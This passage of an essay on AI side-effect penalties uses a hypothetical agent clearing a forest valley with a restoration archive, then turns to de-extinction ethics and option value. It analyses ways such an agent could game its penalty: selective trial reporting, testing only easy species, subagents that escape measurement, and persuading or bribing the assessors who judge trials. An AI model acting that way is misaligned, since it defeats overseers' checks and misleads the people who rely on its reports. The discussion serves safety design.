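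The table compares the RR penalties for clearing the four-state valley. In the middle column, nobody has tested the archive, but it is certain to work in the agent's world model. In the right-hand column, all ten attempts at full restoration have succeeded.

| Rule | Untested archive that the agent trusts | After ten successes in ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Plain undiscounted RR | 0 | 0 |
| Count only returns that the agent has observed | 0.50 | 0 |
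| Use a lower confidence bound from trials | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Require a living duplicate elsewhere | 0.50 | 0.50 until the duplicate exists |
| Count only what people could do with the agent switched off | 0 if the model thinks people could use the archive, otherwise 0.50 | 0 if people could repeat the trials, otherwise 0.50 |
| Give archives no credit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Describe states by living function | 0 | 0 |

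### Observed returns

Krakovna and colleagues' gridworld agents already followed a version of this rule. Their estimates of reachability between different states started at zero and rose only as the agents moved between those states. An agent that has never seen a forest restored from a freezer would therefore set R(3; 1) to 0, whatever its world model predicts.

The rule can make the penalty too small, because the zeros affect both sides of the subtraction. Suppose an agent with no experience clears the valley without making an archive. It doesn't know that it could have made one, so it counts only the intact valley as lost, and its penalty is 1/4 instead of 3/4. If it makes an archive first, it discovers one more state that it then loses, and the penalty is 1/2. A designer can avoid this by starting at zero only for moves from a cleared valley back to an intact one. The penalties are then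 3/4 without an archive and 1/2 with one, which are the correct values when reinstatement is impossible.

Agents on the gridworld boards learned by trial and error. Krakovna and colleagues' agents moved entirely at random at first, and the share of random moves fell to zero over 9,000 episodes. Turner and colleagues' learning agent explored at random for 4,000 of its 6,000 episodes. The board reset after each episode, so a box stuck in a corner did no lasting harm. If clearing and restoring a valley takes 50 years, 9,000 rounds would take 450,000 years in a single valley, or would require 9,000 valleys if run at the same time.

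An agent could explore more carefully. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) describe SafeMDP, an algorithm that starts from a few states known to be safe. It enters a new state only if that state is safe even by a pessimistic estimate and has a safe route back. They demonstrated it with a rover exploring an unknown map.

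But SafeMDP is given in advance where every move leads, and has to learn only which states are safe. In the valley, nobody knows where the move "replant from the freezer" leads. The algorithm also relies on similar states being similarly safe, and Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that the task is impossible without some regularity of this kind.

A forest with a tipping point can break that assumption. In the earlier model with a threshold of 0.3, the forest regrows as long as more than 30 per cent of the valley is still wooded. Suppose an agent clears 10 per cent, then 20 per cent, then 40 per cent, waiting each time and seeing the forest recover fully. It then clears 80 per cent, and the remaining trees die out.

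Observed returns work well for changes that are quick and easy to repeat, such as mowing a meadow. Even for these changes, the gridworld version gives too much credit after a success. Its update assumes a deterministic environment, so a single lucky restoration raises R(3; 1) from 0 to 1 and removes the whole penalty.

### A lower bound from trials

Statistics offers a more gradual way to give credit. Suppose each trial succeeds with an unknown probability p, and all n trials succeed. The chance of that happening is pⁿ. The 95 per cent lower confidence bound is the value of p at which such a run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

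pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

*Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010) gives the equivalent formula for failures, which Sandia National Laboratories uses when judging the reliability of US nuclear weapons. If the designer replaces the agent's own prediction with the bound, the RR penalty for clearing the valley with an archive is (1 − 0.05^(1/n))/2.

| Trials, all successful | Lower bound on success | Penalty | β needed to protect the valley |
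|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 7.7 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 40 |

The last column assumes, as before, that the agent gains 1 point for every step the land is clear. By choosing β, the designer also chooses how much evidence the agent needs. At β = 10, for example, clearing becomes worthwhile only after 14 successes in a row.

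A failure raises the penalty again. In Darby's example, 2 failures in 20 trials give a 95 per cent upper bound of 28.3 per cent on the failure rate and a penalty of 0.14, slightly higher than after 10 trials with no failures.

The bound has to apply to the whole reinstatement, including any retries. Suppose one successful trial gives a bound of 0.05. If the designer treats that as the chance of success per attempt and lets the agent retry forever, the recursive formula gives a reachability of 1, and the penalty disappears.

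The trials must also resemble the case at hand, which is a harder problem. *Deriving the Success Run Theorem* (Jose, 2023) explains the same calculation for factories, where 59 good samples out of 59 give 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of the items are good. The derivation assumes random samples from a practically infinite batch. There is no such batch of valleys, and the one the agent wants to clear may differ from all the others in ways that matter.

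Small populations are also a problem, because nearly every item has to be tested. Darby calculates that with ten items, nine have to pass to give 90 per cent confidence that 90 per cent are good. In a region with ten similar valleys, this means clearing and restoring nine of them, and the result would still allow the tenth to fail. Darby describes a milder version of the problem for weapons that testers never return to the stockpile. If 37 weapons out of 100 pass, the testers can be 90 per cent confident that 95 per cent of the original stockpile works, but only that a little over 92 per cent of the remaining 63 do.

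The trial bound starts at zero credit and rises only when a restoration succeeds, unlike the learned estimates in Eysenbach and colleagues' method. The agent therefore can't raise the bound just by finding a plan that its model overrates.

### A living duplicate

A designer could also refuse any credit until a living copy of the ecosystem is sustaining itself somewhere else. The archive alone then leaves the penalty at 0.50. Once the copy exists, the penalty depends on whether people want this forest in this valley or just a forest of this kind somewhere, a distinction the four-state description leaves out. If any location will do, the penalty falls to zero. If people want the forest in this valley, they would have to move plants and animals back, and the penalty is (1 − p)/2, where p is the chance that the transfer works. Managers have moved living animals many times, which provides some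 evidence about p, with lasting success for Przewalski's horses and a collapse for the ferrets at Meeteetse.

The main drawback is that a duplicate needs its own land, roughly another 1,000 hectares for a 1,000-hectare forest. If another ecosystem already occupies that land, clearing it would incur a further penalty and require another duplicate. The rule is therefore practical only where damaged land is available, such as an old mine or an exhausted field.

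The rule could also defeat the agent's task. An agent told to free land gains little if it has to fill an equal area elsewhere, unless the valley is a more useful site. An agent told to reduce wild animal suffering would have to create a second wild population before removing the first. A supporter of the rule could reply that if a task loses its point once the ecosystem has to survive, the agent could succeed only by destroying the ecosystem, which the penalty ought to discourage.

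A duplicate can also die. If it has a 5 per cent chance of collapse each year, it has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving for ten years. Several duplicates would be safer if they are far enough apart that one fire or disease outbreak can't reach them all.

### Capacity that people hold

RR measures what the agent could reach. The designer could instead measure what people could reach while the agent is switched off:

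R_people(s; x) = max over people's policies of P(they reach x from s while the agent does nothing)

Unlike an inaction rollout, this measure never credits the agent with what it could do later. An archive that only the agent can use therefore leaves the penalty at 0.50, which makes the measure shutdown-safe in Turner's sense. The measure resembles Waghmare and Sufi's requirement that whoever is responsible for a change can already reverse it without outside help, except that here people must be able to reverse it without the agent.

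*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes a close precedent, tested in gridworlds. Others act after the agent has finished, and the agent's reward includes an estimate of how well they will then be able to do. The agent can make this estimate even if it doesn't know who they are or what they want, because it uses a set of possible value functions and a probability for each. Each value function gives the total future reward that someone could expect from a state.

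The agent's choice can depend heavily on how it combines these values. Suppose clearing the valley's forest lowers the value of one neighbour's prospects from 10 to 2 and raises another's from 4 to 15. If the agent weighs them equally, the average rises from 7 to 8.5, so clearing looks beneficial. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also offer a version that ignores gains by capping each value at its starting level. The average then falls from 7 to 3, because the second neighbour's gain no longer offsets the first neighbour's loss.

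They also found that an agent that expects a bad result may prefer never to finish, because the assessment takes place only when it finishes. They proved that this won't happen under certain conditions, one of which is that the agent loses reward at every step. An agent that earns a point for each step that the land is clear doesn't meet that condition, so for the valley the designer would have to assess people's prospects at every step.

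The biggest weakness of measuring people's capacity is that the agent may only be predicting it. If the agent's model wrongly predicts that local scientists could use the archive, the penalty drops to zero, as before. Measuring capacity is therefore safe only alongside trials in which people did the work with the agent switched off.

It can also be unclear what to switch off. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that another agent may be able to reverse one agent's side effects. That other agent could be an independent restoration service or a helper that the first agent built to lower its penalty. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains that a penalty defined by an agent's own future actions can miss what its helpers do. A cautious designer would switch off everything the agent built or controls, but the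 penalty would then ignore some machines that people could actually have used.

### No credit for archives

The simplest rule gives state 3 (cleared, with an archive) the same reachabilities as state 4 (cleared, without one). The penalty for clearing is then 0.75 with or without an archive, and any β above 4/3 protects the valley. This rule requires no trials or estimates of the chance of reinstatement.

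But an agent that clears the valley anyway now has no reason to take samples first, because sampling delays the clearance by a step and loses the agent a point. This is a loss, since samples can help surviving populations elsewhere. The best reply is that samples take little effort to collect, and people can collect them or reward the agent for doing so as a separate task. The penalty for destruction doesn't need to be reduced to encourage sampling.

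The rule also relies on a definition of "archive", and the agent can look for whatever the designer left out, such as potted seedlings or a tank of fish. A safer rule would count something as a means of recovery only if someone has shown that it works.

### Living function

A designer can also exclude stored material from what the penalty credits. A good starting point is *Quantifying species recovery and conservation success to develop an IUCN Green List*, which proposes a definition of a fully recovered species that emphasizes viability, ecological function and representation. Frozen cells meet none of the conditions in the standard that conservationists later adopted, which requires a species to be present, viable and ecologically functional in every part of its native range.

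In the valley, this description leaves only two conditions to average over, a living ecosystem and a cleared one. The agent can reach both from the intact valley. If reinstatement is impossible, it can reach only one from the cleared valley, so the penalty is 0.50 whether or not it has an archive. This removes the credit for merely storing samples. The agent's model must still include the archive, because it may affect whether the ecosystem can return.

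But describing living function doesn't correct an optimistic model. If the agent predicts that the cells will grow into a working forest, the penalty is still zero. The designer also has to decide what counts as viable and functional, but the description can exclude a freezer of cells without settling hard cases, such as whether a plantation is close enough to an old forest.

### Gaming the trials

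Once successful trials lower the penalty, the agent has a reason to test the species that are easiest to reinstate. Common grasses and pond plants might return every time, while the valley's orchids and large mammals never do.

The trials have to cover whole ecosystems, and someone other than the agent should choose the sites. Testing each species separately isn't enough. Suppose an ecosystem depends on 100 species, and each has a 95 per cent chance of returning, independently of the others. The chance that all of them return is about 0.6 per cent. An agent could run 59 successful trials for every species, 5,900 in total, and still have no good evidence that it could restore the ecosystem.

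An agent could also lower its penalty by reporting selectively. If 10 of 20 trials succeed, the lower bound is about 0.30 and the penalty is 0.35. If the agent reports only the 10 successes, the penalty falls to 0.13. To prevent this, people could register every trial before it starts and count any missing result as a failure.

Averages over different kinds of action are even easier to exploit. In Overman and Bayati's method, the penalty weight rises after a harmful outcome and falls slightly after each safe one. With a 5 per cent target, 19 safe actions offset one harmful action, so an agent could mow 19 meadows and then clear an irreplaceable forest without exceeding its target.

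The result of a trial also depends on when it is assessed. After one year, the 2016 ferret release at Meeteetse would have counted as a success, because plague had not yet struck. The designer should fix the assessment date before the trial begins, and make it late enough for the ecosystem to have faced its usual droughts, fires and diseases.

Capacity can also lapse after approval. A laboratory might show ten successful restorations and then close as soon as the agent has cleared the valley. With the stepwise baseline, the agent has already received its only penalty by then, so it has no reason to keep the laboratory open.

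The ordinary inaction baseline handles this better, because the penalty continues for as long as the ecosystem is missing. The designer could also let old trials expire. Suppose β is 5, and ten recent successes have lowered the penalty to 0.13. The agent gains 1 point a year from clearing and loses about 0.65, so clearing is worthwhile. If five of the trials then expire and nobody replaces them, the penalty rises to 0.23 and the agent loses about 1.13 points a year. This gives it a reason to help people renew their capacity, or to restore the valley while they still can.

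But a higher penalty can't bring back lost skills. If the last people who know how to restore the forest have retired, the agent incurs a larger penalty and the forest is still gone. Expiry dates work best when the agent can predict them and each trial stays valid for longer than it takes to run.

### Trials of a whole ecosystem

The most direct way to test reinstatement is to remove an ecosystem and see whether it returns. Simberloff and Wilson came close to this in an experiment reported in *Experimental Zoogeography of Islands* (1969). They fumigated six small mangrove islands in Florida Bay with methyl bromide to remove the insects, spiders and other arthropods, then monitored for a year how new animals colonized the islands.

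The animals came back on their own, fastest on the islands closest to a source of colonists. After two years, every island except the most distant had close to its original number of species, though not necessarily the same species, according to Macmillan Learning's *Figure 45.15 The Theory of Island Biogeography Can Be Tested*. Whether a designer would call this a recovery may depend on whether they require the original species or only a similar number.

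The experiment was also much easier than restoring the valley. The researchers set out to remove only the animals, the islands were small, colonists could arrive from nearby, and nobody had to grow anything from stored material. A similar trial on a whole valley would have to remove the trees too, and we would learn little from it about a species that lives nowhere else, because no outside population could recolonize the valley.

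It would be better to run trials on land that people have already damaged. Restoring an abandoned mine from stored seeds and cells destroys nothing new, and a failure leaves the site no worse than before. The evidence is less direct, since a mine has different soil from a cleared forest and may have living forest around it. But if an agent can't restore a mine next to a forest, we shouldn't accept its claim that it could restore the forest after clearing it.

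### Harm to animals and the cost of capacity

Trials can harm many animals. If each trial required a new founding group of 50 cloned foals, and each group took about 275 embryos, 59 trials would need more than 16,000 embryo transfers for a single species. Most transfers would fail, and the surviving foals would face whatever risks the trial was testing. An agent tasked with reducing animal suffering could cause much of the harm it was supposed to prevent by running such a programme.

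The designer could reduce this harm by counting work that people are already doing, such as breeding endangered animals for release. This work helps living populations whether or not anyone clears the valley. The penalty should not credit an agent for causing extra suffering just to complete its trials.

AUP also penalizes the agent for building a laboratory, which could discourage it from gaining the capacity that the trials are meant to demonstrate. In the earlier example, building the laboratory added 83 to the penalty before scaling, and the agent did better to clear the valley first and only plan to build one. If trials are required, the agent does better to build first. An agent that clears first gets no credit for its plan and loses all 250 points of the living-ecosystem reward. If it builds the laboratory and completes ten successful trials before clearing, the bound is 0.74 and the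 loss from clearing is about 98. Adding the 83 for the laboratory brings the total to 181, which is still less than 250.

If people own and run the laboratory, the agent's own abilities may hardly change, so the penalty would largely disappear. But standard AUP would also give no credit for people's capacity. A designer could combine two measures, penalizing any change in the agent's abilities but only losses in people's abilities. The agent would still have a reason to accept shutdown, and it could help people build a laboratory without penalty. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

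### Changes that would have been worthwhile

Strict rules also block good changes. Suppose people want an agent to remove a plantation that has dried out a bog. If the agent gets no credit for replanting, removing the plantation carries the same penalty as removing an old forest, and a β high enough to protect the forest would also stop the agent from removing the plantation. Turner and colleagues saw an extreme version of this in their gridworlds. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary total to zero, so the learning agent never reached the goal when λ was above 1.

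The lower bound works better for the plantation than a blanket refusal does. Foresters routinely replant commercial trees, so there could be a long record of reinstatement. After 1,000 successes and no failures, the penalty would be about 0.0015. The penalty for the old forest, which has no successful reinstatement on record, would still be 0.50.

Some worthwhile changes have no demonstrated reversal. For example, an agent might be able to eradicate a disease-carrying insect that lives only in one valley, and people might never want it back. Any rule that requires a demonstration would impose the full penalty for losing the insect. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback which future tasks matter. If no plausible future task needs the insect, losing it would add nothing to the penalty. That seems better than pretending the insect could be restored, because it makes people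 state openly that they accept the loss.

### The combination that holds up best

The strongest design describes states by their living function, so stored material alone doesn't reduce the penalty. It replaces the agent's prediction of reinstatement with a lower bound from complete trials, which people must have carried out with the agent and everything it controls switched off. Trial results expire, and the penalty continues until the ecosystem returns. For any species that lives only in the valley, the designer also requires several self-sustaining populations elsewhere before the agent clears anything. No published work appears to propose this combination, and nobody has tested whether an agent could circumvent it.

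The following figures show how it would work in the valley, without discounting.

| Situation | Penalty for clearing |
|---|---|
| No archive | 0.50 |
| Archive that the agent is certain will work | 0.50 |
| Ten successful trials that only the agent could repeat | 0.50 |
| Ten successful trials by people without the agent | 0.13 |
| The same, after five of the trials have expired | 0.23 |

Discounting would also penalize the wait for restoration. If restoration took 50 years and the yearly discount factor were 0.99, the penalty after ten successful trials by people would be about 0.28 instead of 0.13.

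If an old forest's total biomass and mix of species take more than 120 years to recover, a trial that started today couldn't count as a success before the late 2140s. Until then, this design would have the same effect as refusing all credit, so a designer who only has to protect old forests could use that simpler rule.

The trials are worthwhile for ecosystems that recover quickly. Suppose a type of farm pond returns to full function within two years. People could restore 14 damaged ponds at the same time, and if all 14 recovered, an agent with a β of 10 could clear a similar pond. A flat refusal would block the clearing despite good evidence that people could reverse it.

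The design still depends on the people who run and judge the trials. In biodiversity offsetting, someone who profits from clearing a habitat has an incentive to call a poor restoration a success. The agent has the same incentive, and it might persuade the judges, choose what data they see or offer them something they want. Independent assessors would help, particularly if their pay didn't depend on their findings. They would also need to inspect the restored sites without relying on the agent's measurements.

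## If the ecosystem came back, would the loss be undone?

Suppose the agent clears the valley and later restores it from its archive so well that no biologist could tell the new forest from the old one. Today's stored material is nowhere near good enough for that, but assuming it were lets us ask whether a full recovery would make up for the clearance.

The answer depends on what made the valley valuable. If it was valuable as a forest of a certain kind, a perfect copy makes up for everything except the years without a forest, and an agent that will actually supply the copy deserves a low penalty. If the forest's own history mattered, or the lives of the particular animals in it, even a perfect copy leaves something lost, and RR and AUP normally don't count that loss. People who care mainly about suffering may not want the forest back at all.

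### The same kind of forest

One view that favours the agent treats a species as a type, like gold. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, even if it formed after all other gold in the universe had disappeared. Slater and Clatterbuck, in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, explain that if intrinsic features defined a species like this, extinction would only mean that the species has no members for now. They add that few philosophers accept the traditional version of this view, because members of a species vary too much genetically.

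A more popular view treats each species as a historical thing, like an individual animal, with one beginning and one end. The philosopher David Hull argued that an extinct species can never return, because reproduction needs an unbroken chain through time. Slater and Clatterbuck reply that species normally continue this way, but that this doesn't mean they have to. A watch taken apart and reassembled is still the same watch. Researchers have grown fertile plants from 30,000-year-old fruit tissue found in Siberian permafrost. If that tissue had been all that remained of the species, it would be odd to say the new plants belonged to a different one. Human help doesn't seem to matter much, since a gorilla conceived by in vitro fertilization is still a gorilla.

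Siipi and Finkelman, in *The Extinction and De-Extinction of Species*, distinguish four ways to describe a successful revival.

| Description | Do the new animals belong to the old species? | Is the species extinct? |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | No, they are copies | Yes, permanently |
| Re-creation | Yes | Yes, despite its living members |
| Non-extinction | Yes | No, and it never was |
| Literal resurrection | Yes | It was, but no longer is |

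Re-creation fits none of the species definitions they consider. The other three each fit some of them, so the choice among those three depends on how one already defines a species.

The "non-extinction" view would help the agent most, because it holds that the valley's species never disappeared while their cells were in the freezer. In an essay described by Longreads (2026), Qureshi objects that calling such species "evolutionarily torpid" turns extinction "from a permanent loss into a temporary inconvenience". In RR, the non-extinction view would amount to a distance measure that puts the cleared valley with an archive right next to the intact one. But the valley is bare whatever we call the species, and frozen cells can't pollinate plants. A designer can therefore leave the question of identity open and ask what the living animals and plants were needed for.

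Slater and Clatterbuck similarly think that whether a cloned mammoth is a mammoth depends on why one is asking. Biologists might learn a lot from it about how mammoth bodies worked but little about how mammoths behaved. In *Why wake the dead?*, Lean rejects the idea that de-extinction has to recreate the lost species to count as de-extinction. Lean groups de-extinction technologies together because they use the remnants of extinct populations as a resource.

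Some conservationists would accept a rough copy. In *Philosophers On The Science & Ethics of Resurrecting Extinct Species* (Hiller, Odenbaugh and colleagues, 2025), Persinger and Palmer welcome a shift from genetic purity to ecological function. They suggest that an animal could be merely "thylacine-ish" (the thylacine is an extinct Australian predator), as long as it thrives and plays a useful role in its ecosystem. They don't think Colossal's wolves meet this standard, because the dire wolf's environment is long gone and ordinary wolves could fill any role that remains.

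If only the type of ecosystem or its function matters, a low penalty is correct for an agent that can restore the valley and does. The loophole is still a defect when the agent overestimates its archive or never uses it, because the ecosystem then never comes back. Even with a reliable archive, the ecosystem is missing for decades, and undiscounted relative reachability does not penalize that gap.

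Slater and Clatterbuck worry that conservation would suffer if reviving extinct species became easy. Laws that protect endangered species would then prevent only gaps in a species' existence, or the cost of reviving it. Campaigns to save pandas and wolves, which also protect the habitat of many less popular species, would be much weaker. People would probably revive only the popular animals. An agent whose penalty depended on a short list of well-known species would likewise have an incentive to revive only those species.

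### Where the forest came from

In his 1982 philosophical essay *Faking Nature*, Elliot argues that even a perfect copy of an ecosystem would be worth less than the original. His main example is a company that wants to mine sand dunes for rutile, a titanium ore, and promises to rebuild them afterwards. He calls the company's claim that the rebuilt dunes would make up for the destroyed ones "the restoration thesis".

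Elliot compares nature with art. Suppose the local council has to destroy a fragile sculpture in your garden to lay sewage pipes, and offers a replica that no expert could tell from the original. You might accept it as better than nothing, but hardly full compensation. Or suppose someone gives you a Vermeer for your birthday, and you then learn that Vermeer didn't paint it and that it is an exact copy of a painting that no longer exists. Elliot thinks that we value wild places partly for their origins too, because they developed without us and have an unbroken connection with the past.

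Elliot applies this to John, a wilderness lover who visits a forest that restorers have regrown on an old strip mine. All the original species of trees and animals are back, and John believes nobody has ever touched the place. Elliot says John has been cheated even if he never finds out, just as you would lose something if a thief secretly replaced your Vermeer with a copy.

Elliot doesn't claim that a restored forest is worthless or that everything natural is good, since diseases are natural. He also concedes that natural origin is only one value among many, so other considerations could still justify the mine. Elliot (1994) describes what the restored forest lacks as a relational property, having evolved naturally. An exact physical copy can lack this property because it depends on how the forest came about, not on what the forest is made of.

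A designer could include this property in RR by recording whether the living forest is original or regrown. The valley then has six states: original, regrown or cleared, each with or without an archive. From the original valley, the agent can reach all six. After clearing it with an archive that is certain to work, the agent can reach only the four regrown or cleared states, so the undiscounted penalty is 2/6 instead of zero. If the agent gains 1 point for each step the land is clear, β must exceed 3 to protect the valley. The penalty discourages clearing without ruling it out, which fits Elliot's concession.

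On Elliot's view, the loophole is a defect in the measure even when the ecosystem is perfectly restored, and a better description of the states can partly fix it. The designer still has to choose which history counts. If any past disturbance made a state count as different, an agent that mowed a meadow could never get the original meadow back, and nearly every action would incur a penalty.

In *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, Light thinks that Elliot's comparison of restoration with forgery goes too far. Light distinguishes "malicious" restorations, which people promise in order to justify new damage, from "benevolent" ones, which repair past damage and can't serve as an excuse for causing it. A benevolent restoration can be more like repairing a painting than forging one. For example, restorers who pull out introduced weeds so that native plants can return are removing someone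 else's additions and letting the original system work again.

But rebuilding a whole valley from a freezer replaces almost everything. Light compares restorations that add new material with the repair of Michelangelo's *Pietà* after a 1972 attack, when restorers used a plaster cast to replace fragments they couldn't recover. Light accepts that the result is partly their work and lacks the original's value, though it would be worth even less if they had hidden the repair to fool visitors.

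Light's distinction counts against the loophole whether or not a copy is worth less than an original. The agent gets a lower penalty because it could restore the ecosystem later, so the prospect of repair helps to justify the damage. By Light's standard, the agent could earn credit for replanting a valley someone else had cleared, but not for being able to replant one it plans to clear itself.

Campbell, in *On the Authenticity of De-extinct Organisms, and the Genesis Argument*, accepts Elliot's point about landscapes but denies that it applies to species. Rocks and canyons don't reproduce, so a copy of a canyon lacks the history of the original, but animals reproduce all the time. If you hear a rare bird sing and hope that your grandchildren will hear one too, you will be satisfied if they hear its descendant, which has the same evolved design.

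Campbell argues that a faithful copy inherits the origin of its design. If builders copy a house, the original architect designed the copy too. A mother bird passes on a design that evolved over millions of years. A laboratory that accurately copied the genes of the huia, an extinct New Zealand bird, would do the same, so the new huia's design would still come from natural selection even though biologists built the bird.

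This seems right about the design, but people may value other parts of a species' history. Slater and Clatterbuck suggest that a species may be valuable partly because it existed independently of humans. Copying a huia's genes in a laboratory wouldn't restore that independence.

On Campbell's account, perfect restorations of the valley's birds and trees could have everything that mattered about the originals' evolutionary past. The riverbanks, old soils and positions of the trees are more like a landscape, and in the restored valley the agent would have made or arranged them. A designer who agreed with Campbell could therefore give the agent full credit for species that return but much less for the restored place.

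Campbell also describes a use of de-extinction that resembles the agent's reasoning. If conservationists can't save every species, they could prioritize those that would be hardest to revive and let some of the others go extinct for now. He suggests a new category, "irrevocably extinct", for species that nobody could bring back. Letting some species go extinct makes sense when there isn't enough money to save them all, but the agent in the valley can leave the forest alone.

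### The animals that die

Restoring a species doesn't bring back the members that died. A clone of a dead deer is a different deer with its own life.

Hiller illustrates the difference with an American plan to protect the northern spotted owl by killing up to 470,000 barred owls, a competing species. The government's impact assessment found no significant effect on barred owls as a species, because the plan would kill less than 1 per cent of them. Hiller objects that the assessment gives no weight to what happens to the owls that die.

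RR also leaves out the animals that are killed or never born. Suppose 10,000 animals live in the valley, each for five years on average, and the agent restores it 50 years after clearing it. The clearance kills up to 10,000 animals. About 2,000 more would have been born each year until the restoration, so another 100,000 never live. If the agent will certainly be able to restore the valley, the undiscounted penalty is zero. It would still be zero if the agent cleared and restored the valley ten times, killing 10,000 animals each time.

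Philosophers disagree about whether the 100,000 missing lives are a loss. On the total view in population ethics, their absence makes the world worse if those lives would have been good. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and an animal that never exists is not worse off. Both views count the deaths of the 10,000 animals the agent kills as a loss, at least if those animals would have gone on to live well.

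A designer could include individual animals in the description of the states. With the ordinary inaction baseline, killing an animal that would have lived three more years would then count as a three-year loss, which is a reasonable way to count what the animal lost. But the agent would have to keep track of every animal, and no archive could reduce the penalty for losing one. It would be simpler to penalize killing in the agent's reward. If individual animals are what matters, the designer needs to measure how many deaths the agent causes rather than reversibility, because no death is reversible.

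Reinstatement could also harm animals. Hiller cites warnings by Kasperbauer and Browning that developing the technology will produce many animals with painful deformities, and that nobody can properly prepare laboratory-born animals for the wild. Hiller thinks Colossal's first three wolves will probably have decent lives, with regular food and medical care, but an animal that the agent releases into a restored valley would get neither.

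### If most of the animals suffer

Suffering-focused views prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. On these views, an intact valley may not be worth protecting. Suppose a female frog lays 2,000 eggs in her lifetime. If the population is stable, on average only two grow into frogs that breed. Most of the other 1,998 die young, many by starving or being eaten. If tadpoles can suffer, the pond may contain far more misery than pleasure.

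Someone who holds such a view could see clearing the valley as an improvement and restoring it as a return of the harm. RR and AUP then penalize the agent for doing good, and the loophole reduces a penalty that shouldn't have existed. But the archive could also do harm on this view, because someone could use it to start the suffering again. Undiscounted RR makes this worse, because the agent must preserve the archive to keep its penalty low. Again, reversibility is the wrong measure, because what matters is how much the animals suffer with and without the forest.

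Even so, a person who cares only about suffering has reasons to be careful about clearing the valley. The clearance could kill animals painfully, and the open ground might fill with insects that fare no better than the frogs. Hiller thinks that nobody could track the net effects of de-extinction on other animals' welfare, but that this is no reason to ignore them. Someone unsure whether the valley contains more suffering than happiness may want to be able to change course after learning more.

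### What a way back is worth

Being able to change course has a value of its own. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017) defines the option value of a choice as the expected value of having it available. It treats a decision that costs twice as much to reverse as half as reversible. It adds that reversibility is useful only when we are uncertain and can learn more, so being able to change our minds gains us nothing if we already know what the valley is worth or could never find out.

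Arrow and Fisher introduced quasi-option value in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which applies this idea to developments that nobody can undo. For example, suppose cleared land in the valley is worth 10 in the first period and 50 in the second. The standing forest is worth 5 in the first period. In the second, it has a 40 per cent chance of being worth 100 and a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10, for an average of 46. People will learn which value is correct when the second period begins.

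Clearing at once is worth 10 + 50 = 60. A firm commitment to keep the forest is worth 5 + 46 = 51, so a simple comparison favours clearing. But people could also wait, keep the forest if it turns out to be valuable, and clear it otherwise:

5 + 0.4 · 100 + 0.6 · 50 = 75

Waiting beats clearing at once by 15. OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the term for this difference, between waiting and the better of the two immediate commitments. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, uses a slightly different comparison, in which people leave the forest standing in the first period either way. With F for the forest's value in the second period and D for the cleared land's, the formula is

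E[max(F, D)] − max(E[F], E[D])

The first term is the average result when people choose after learning the forest's value, and the second is the result when they choose using averages alone. Here the difference is 70 − 50 = 20. It is never negative, because people who learn more can still make the choice they would have made without the information. It doesn't depend on risk aversion.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that clearing is permanent. Suppose instead that the agent clears the valley immediately but can restore the forest at the start of the second period if it turns out to be worth having.

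| After clearing at once | Expected value |
|---|---|
| No way back | 60 |
| Certain restoration, free | 80 |
| Certain restoration at a cost of 20 | 72 |
| One attempt at a cost of 20 that works half the time | 62 |

In the last case, a failed attempt leaves cleared land that is still worth 50.

If the forest could certainly be restored at no cost, clearing it now would be better than waiting, because people would get the use of the land now and could still have the forest later. On this view, a real ability to restore the forest preserves part of what an irreversibility penalty protects, so the agent deserves part of the reduction in its penalty.

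However, RR gives restoration too much credit when it is expensive. At a cost of 20, waiting is better than clearing (75 points to 72), but the undiscounted penalty is zero, the same as when restoration is free. For the attempt that works half the time, RR halves the penalty that would apply with a useless archive, from 0.50 to 0.25. But that attempt adds only 2 points to the value of clearing, a tenth of what free and certain restoration adds.

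The figures also assume that someone restores the forest whenever it proves valuable. An agent that earns its reward from cleared land would never restore it, and if nobody else can use the archive, people are left with 60. The option to restore the forest has value for people only if they can use it themselves or make the agent use it.

An archive can preserve some option value even if no organism is ever grown from it. In the OECD's example, the forest may turn out to be valuable because it contains useful genetic information. A stored sequence could keep some of that information after the forest is gone. This benefit doesn't depend on restoring the forest, so a designer should count it separately.

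Quasi-option value may also be small compared with the other benefits at stake. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rica's tropical forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. But accounting for this uncertainty mattered considerably less than properly estimating the forests' ordinary benefits, including those to the rest of the world.

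*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) distinguishes irreversibility as lost option value from irreversibility as a harm different in kind from anything that could compensate for it. Sunstein thinks the second meaning fits extinction better. If he is right, a table of expected values leaves out some of what people mean when they call the loss of a species irreversible, and an easier way to bring the species back doesn't fully address their concern.

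### The bucket of water

Armstrong's example of a robot that kicks a bucket of water into a pool shows why no formula can choose between these views by itself. Whether refilling the bucket reverses the action depends on what people valued about the water, and the same is true of restoring the valley. Restocking it with the same species may satisfy someone who values that type of ecosystem, but it would not satisfy Elliot or anyone who cared about the animals that died.

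Michael Cohen, a commenter on Armstrong's essay, was more hopeful about AUP than Armstrong. Most goals don't depend on particular molecules, so the penalty for spilling the water should roughly match the cost of replacing it with water that works equally well. An expensive mixture of salts would then get more protection than tap water, even if nobody had told the robot what people prefer. In the valley, the penalty would be roughly the price of a replacement forest, which suits someone who values the forest for what it does. But as restoration became cheaper, the penalty would fall for every valley, including those that people value for their age, and the cost of cloning a deer is a poor measure of what the first deer lost.

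Turner thought Armstrong had framed the problem wrongly. He replied that AUP's purpose is to stop an agent from taking our power, so it doesn't try to work out what people would regard as a small change. On this view, a low penalty for clearing the valley isn't necessarily a defect, as long as people can still correct the agent.

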